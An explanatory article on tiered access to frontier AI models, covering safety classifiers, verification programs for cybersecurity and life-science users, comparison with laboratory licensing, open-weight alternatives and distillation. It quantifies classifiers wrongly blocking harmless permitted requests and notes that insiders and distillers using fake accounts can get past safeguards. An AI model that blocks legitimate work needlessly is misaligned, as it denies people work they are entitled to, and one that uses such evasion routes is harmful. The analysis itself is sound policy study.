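| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2, with safeguards | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks | 75.3% | 74.6% | 58.7% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | Not given | 82.6%, without safeguards |

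How much the safeguards hinder a biologist depends heavily on the task. On the mixed science tasks, they lowered the score by less than one point, presumably because they rarely intervened. A biologist whose every request goes to Opus might lose closer to 17 points, the gap between the first and last columns. In protein design, Opus 5.5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5.2, but it was tested without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

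### Why wrong blocks are hard to avoid

A classifier can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones because malicious requests are rare. In an invented example, users send a model 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that blocks 95 percent of the malicious requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones would block 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the developer cut the wrong blocks by 85 percent without missing any more malicious requests, the classifier would still block about 15,000 harmless requests, or about 158 for each malicious one.

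An earlier version of Anthropic's cybersecurity rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, separates activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from those that defenders also need, such as developing tools to exploit flaws. It blocks both by default, but approved users can have only the second kind unblocked.

Since September, Anthropic has also let any Fable user search for software flaws, but not write attacks that exploit them. It expected that, with this and other changes, its cybersecurity safeguards would cause about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Attackers also need to find flaws, so Anthropic is accepting some risk to help the many people who want to repair them.

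| Request | Any Fable user | Approved user |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday biology and medical questions | Usually answered | Answered |
| Life-science research | Goes to an Opus model | Answered under the life-science program |
| Searching for software flaws | Mostly answered | Answered |
| Writing attacks to test a system | Goes to an Opus model | Depends on the level of access |
| Writing ransomware | Blocked | Blocked |

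Only approved users can make requests whose wording does not reveal whether the purpose is good or bad. To judge such a request, a company has to know something about the person making it.

### One model for two groups of users

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and cost the same per token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

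Access has widened since spring, with interruptions. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its program for sharing Mythos Preview, to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that those who already had Mythos Preview would get Mythos 5. US export controls later halted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for some American organizations only after the government approved.

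Mythos 5.1 also went only to American organizations at first. Anthropic developed the life-science program with the US government. In September, it said it had enrolled the first participants but did not say how many. It has since expanded both programs. Without counts of applications, approvals and refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether the life-science program serves most of the biologists who need it or only a few.

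The cybersecurity program is open to more kinds of applicants. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* lists three levels of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Organizations that use the company's developer interface or enterprise plan can apply for any of them. Independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software and bug hunters can apply only for Defense.

Checks continue after approval. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos sessions for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It is also introducing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure, where automated monitoring checks them. Anthropic says that under this system the customer carries out any human review by default. This protects trade secrets and patient data, but a customer reviewing its own staff's suspicious sessions has the same conflict of interest as a university committee reviewing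 a colleague's experiment.

Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI similarly offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, after considering their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Under the terms in *Trusted access for biology research*, customers may only do research that their institution has authorized and that they described in an approved application. Vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching can qualify.

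Under these terms, reviewers get a description of the project, which they usually lack with a general-purpose model. OpenAI can ask what a customer plans to do, as a funding agency does, and later compare the plan with how the customer uses the model.

### How this differs from licensing a laboratory

An access program resembles the registration that laboratories need before they can hold certain dangerous pathogens. A laboratory without federal approval cannot legally keep those pathogens anywhere in the United States, but a biologist whom Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI or download an open-weight model. Companies also have a commercial interest in whom they accept, and an applicant who thinks a refusal was unfair may have nobody outside the company to appeal to.

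The federal rules also require a check on each person, whereas OpenAI's published criteria focus on the institution. An institution can have excellent security and still employ someone dangerous, as the Army laboratory where Bruce Ivins worked apparently did. Chan and colleagues warn that safeguards on the model are less effective against insiders, who can get past verification and monitoring. An access program could reduce this danger by approving named individuals at each institution and giving each person a separate login.

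In other ways, a company has better control than a laboratory inspector, who may visit only once a year. The company can examine every request soon after it arrives and cut off a user the same day. But it sees only what people ask the model, not what they do in the laboratory. It also cannot take back an answer it has given, and an approved user could pass that answer to someone who would never have qualified for access.

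### Who is left out, and who gets through

All these protections sometimes fail, but they can still be worth having because stopping most attempts at misuse prevents most of the harm. Combining them also helps. If a classifier and a vetting process each independently missed 10 percent of malicious users, only 1 percent would get past both. In practice the failures are probably related, since someone skilled enough to deceive one is more likely to deceive the other.

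Vetting also favors large institutions. A university with a legal department and a biosafety office can fill in the forms and sign a service agreement more easily than a two-person company or a laboratory in a poor country. The biosafety survey found that institutions with more biosafety staff were more likely to review work beyond the official lists, which gives companies some reason to trust them. But size is not a good guide to safety, because a small laboratory doing harmless research may pose less risk than a large one working on dangerous viruses.

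Defense Access for individuals is a partial answer in cybersecurity, where much of the world's software depends on volunteers. In biology, a scientific society or public funder could similarly vouch for small laboratories, so that each company did not have to investigate them. Companies could also publish approval rates by country and type of applicant, which would show whether a program was biased without revealing anyone's research.

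People who fail the vetting, or never apply, can turn to open-weight models, which are only months behind. Vetting therefore hinders legitimate scientists less, but it also protects less against attackers. If an open-weight model can do everything Mythos does in some field, vetting in that field mostly adds paperwork without adding protection. While Mythos is much better, vetting protects more, but honest researchers who cannot get access also lose more. A company should therefore review its restrictions whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, and drop those that no longer keep any capability out of reach.

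Developers of open-weight models could make this route less dangerous by filtering their training data. O'Brien thinks they are only now starting to invest in even this limited method, and wants them to fund research on stronger ones immediately. A Reuters report cited in the discussion under O'Brien's post said that Moonshot had curbed the hacking ability of a new Kimi model. One commenter describes data filtering as part of the company's approach and calls the results weak.

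### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. When someone distills a rival's model, its capabilities can reappear in a model that has none of the original's safeguards and whose weights anyone can download. This moves *k* closer to 1 in the sum for displacement, because an attacker blocked by the original developer loses less by switching to another model.

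Anthropic says distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. Distillation is not itself illegal, but both companies' terms restrict using it to build competing models.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, because American companies have a commercial reason to blame copying and Chinese companies have a reason to credit their own engineers. If distillation accounts for most of the progress, stopping it would lengthen the lag behind closed models and make restricted access more useful. Even perfect enforcement would gain little time if Chinese developers would have made most of the same progress without distillation.

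Safeguards on the original model may limit what a copy distilled from it learns, since an answer that a classifier blocks cannot become training data. O'Brien and colleagues mention a related experiment in which other researchers used distillation to produce small models that durably lacked unwanted knowledge. But a model's skill at coding and reasoning shows in nearly all its answers, including harmless ones, so distillation is likely to spread hacking ability, which grew out of those skills, more easily than specialized knowledge of viruses.

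Defending against distillation can also inconvenience legitimate customers. In September, Anthropic changed its developer interface to block one common distillation technique, but at first only for new accounts. When it extends the change to all customers, starting with future models, a small number will have to adjust their software.
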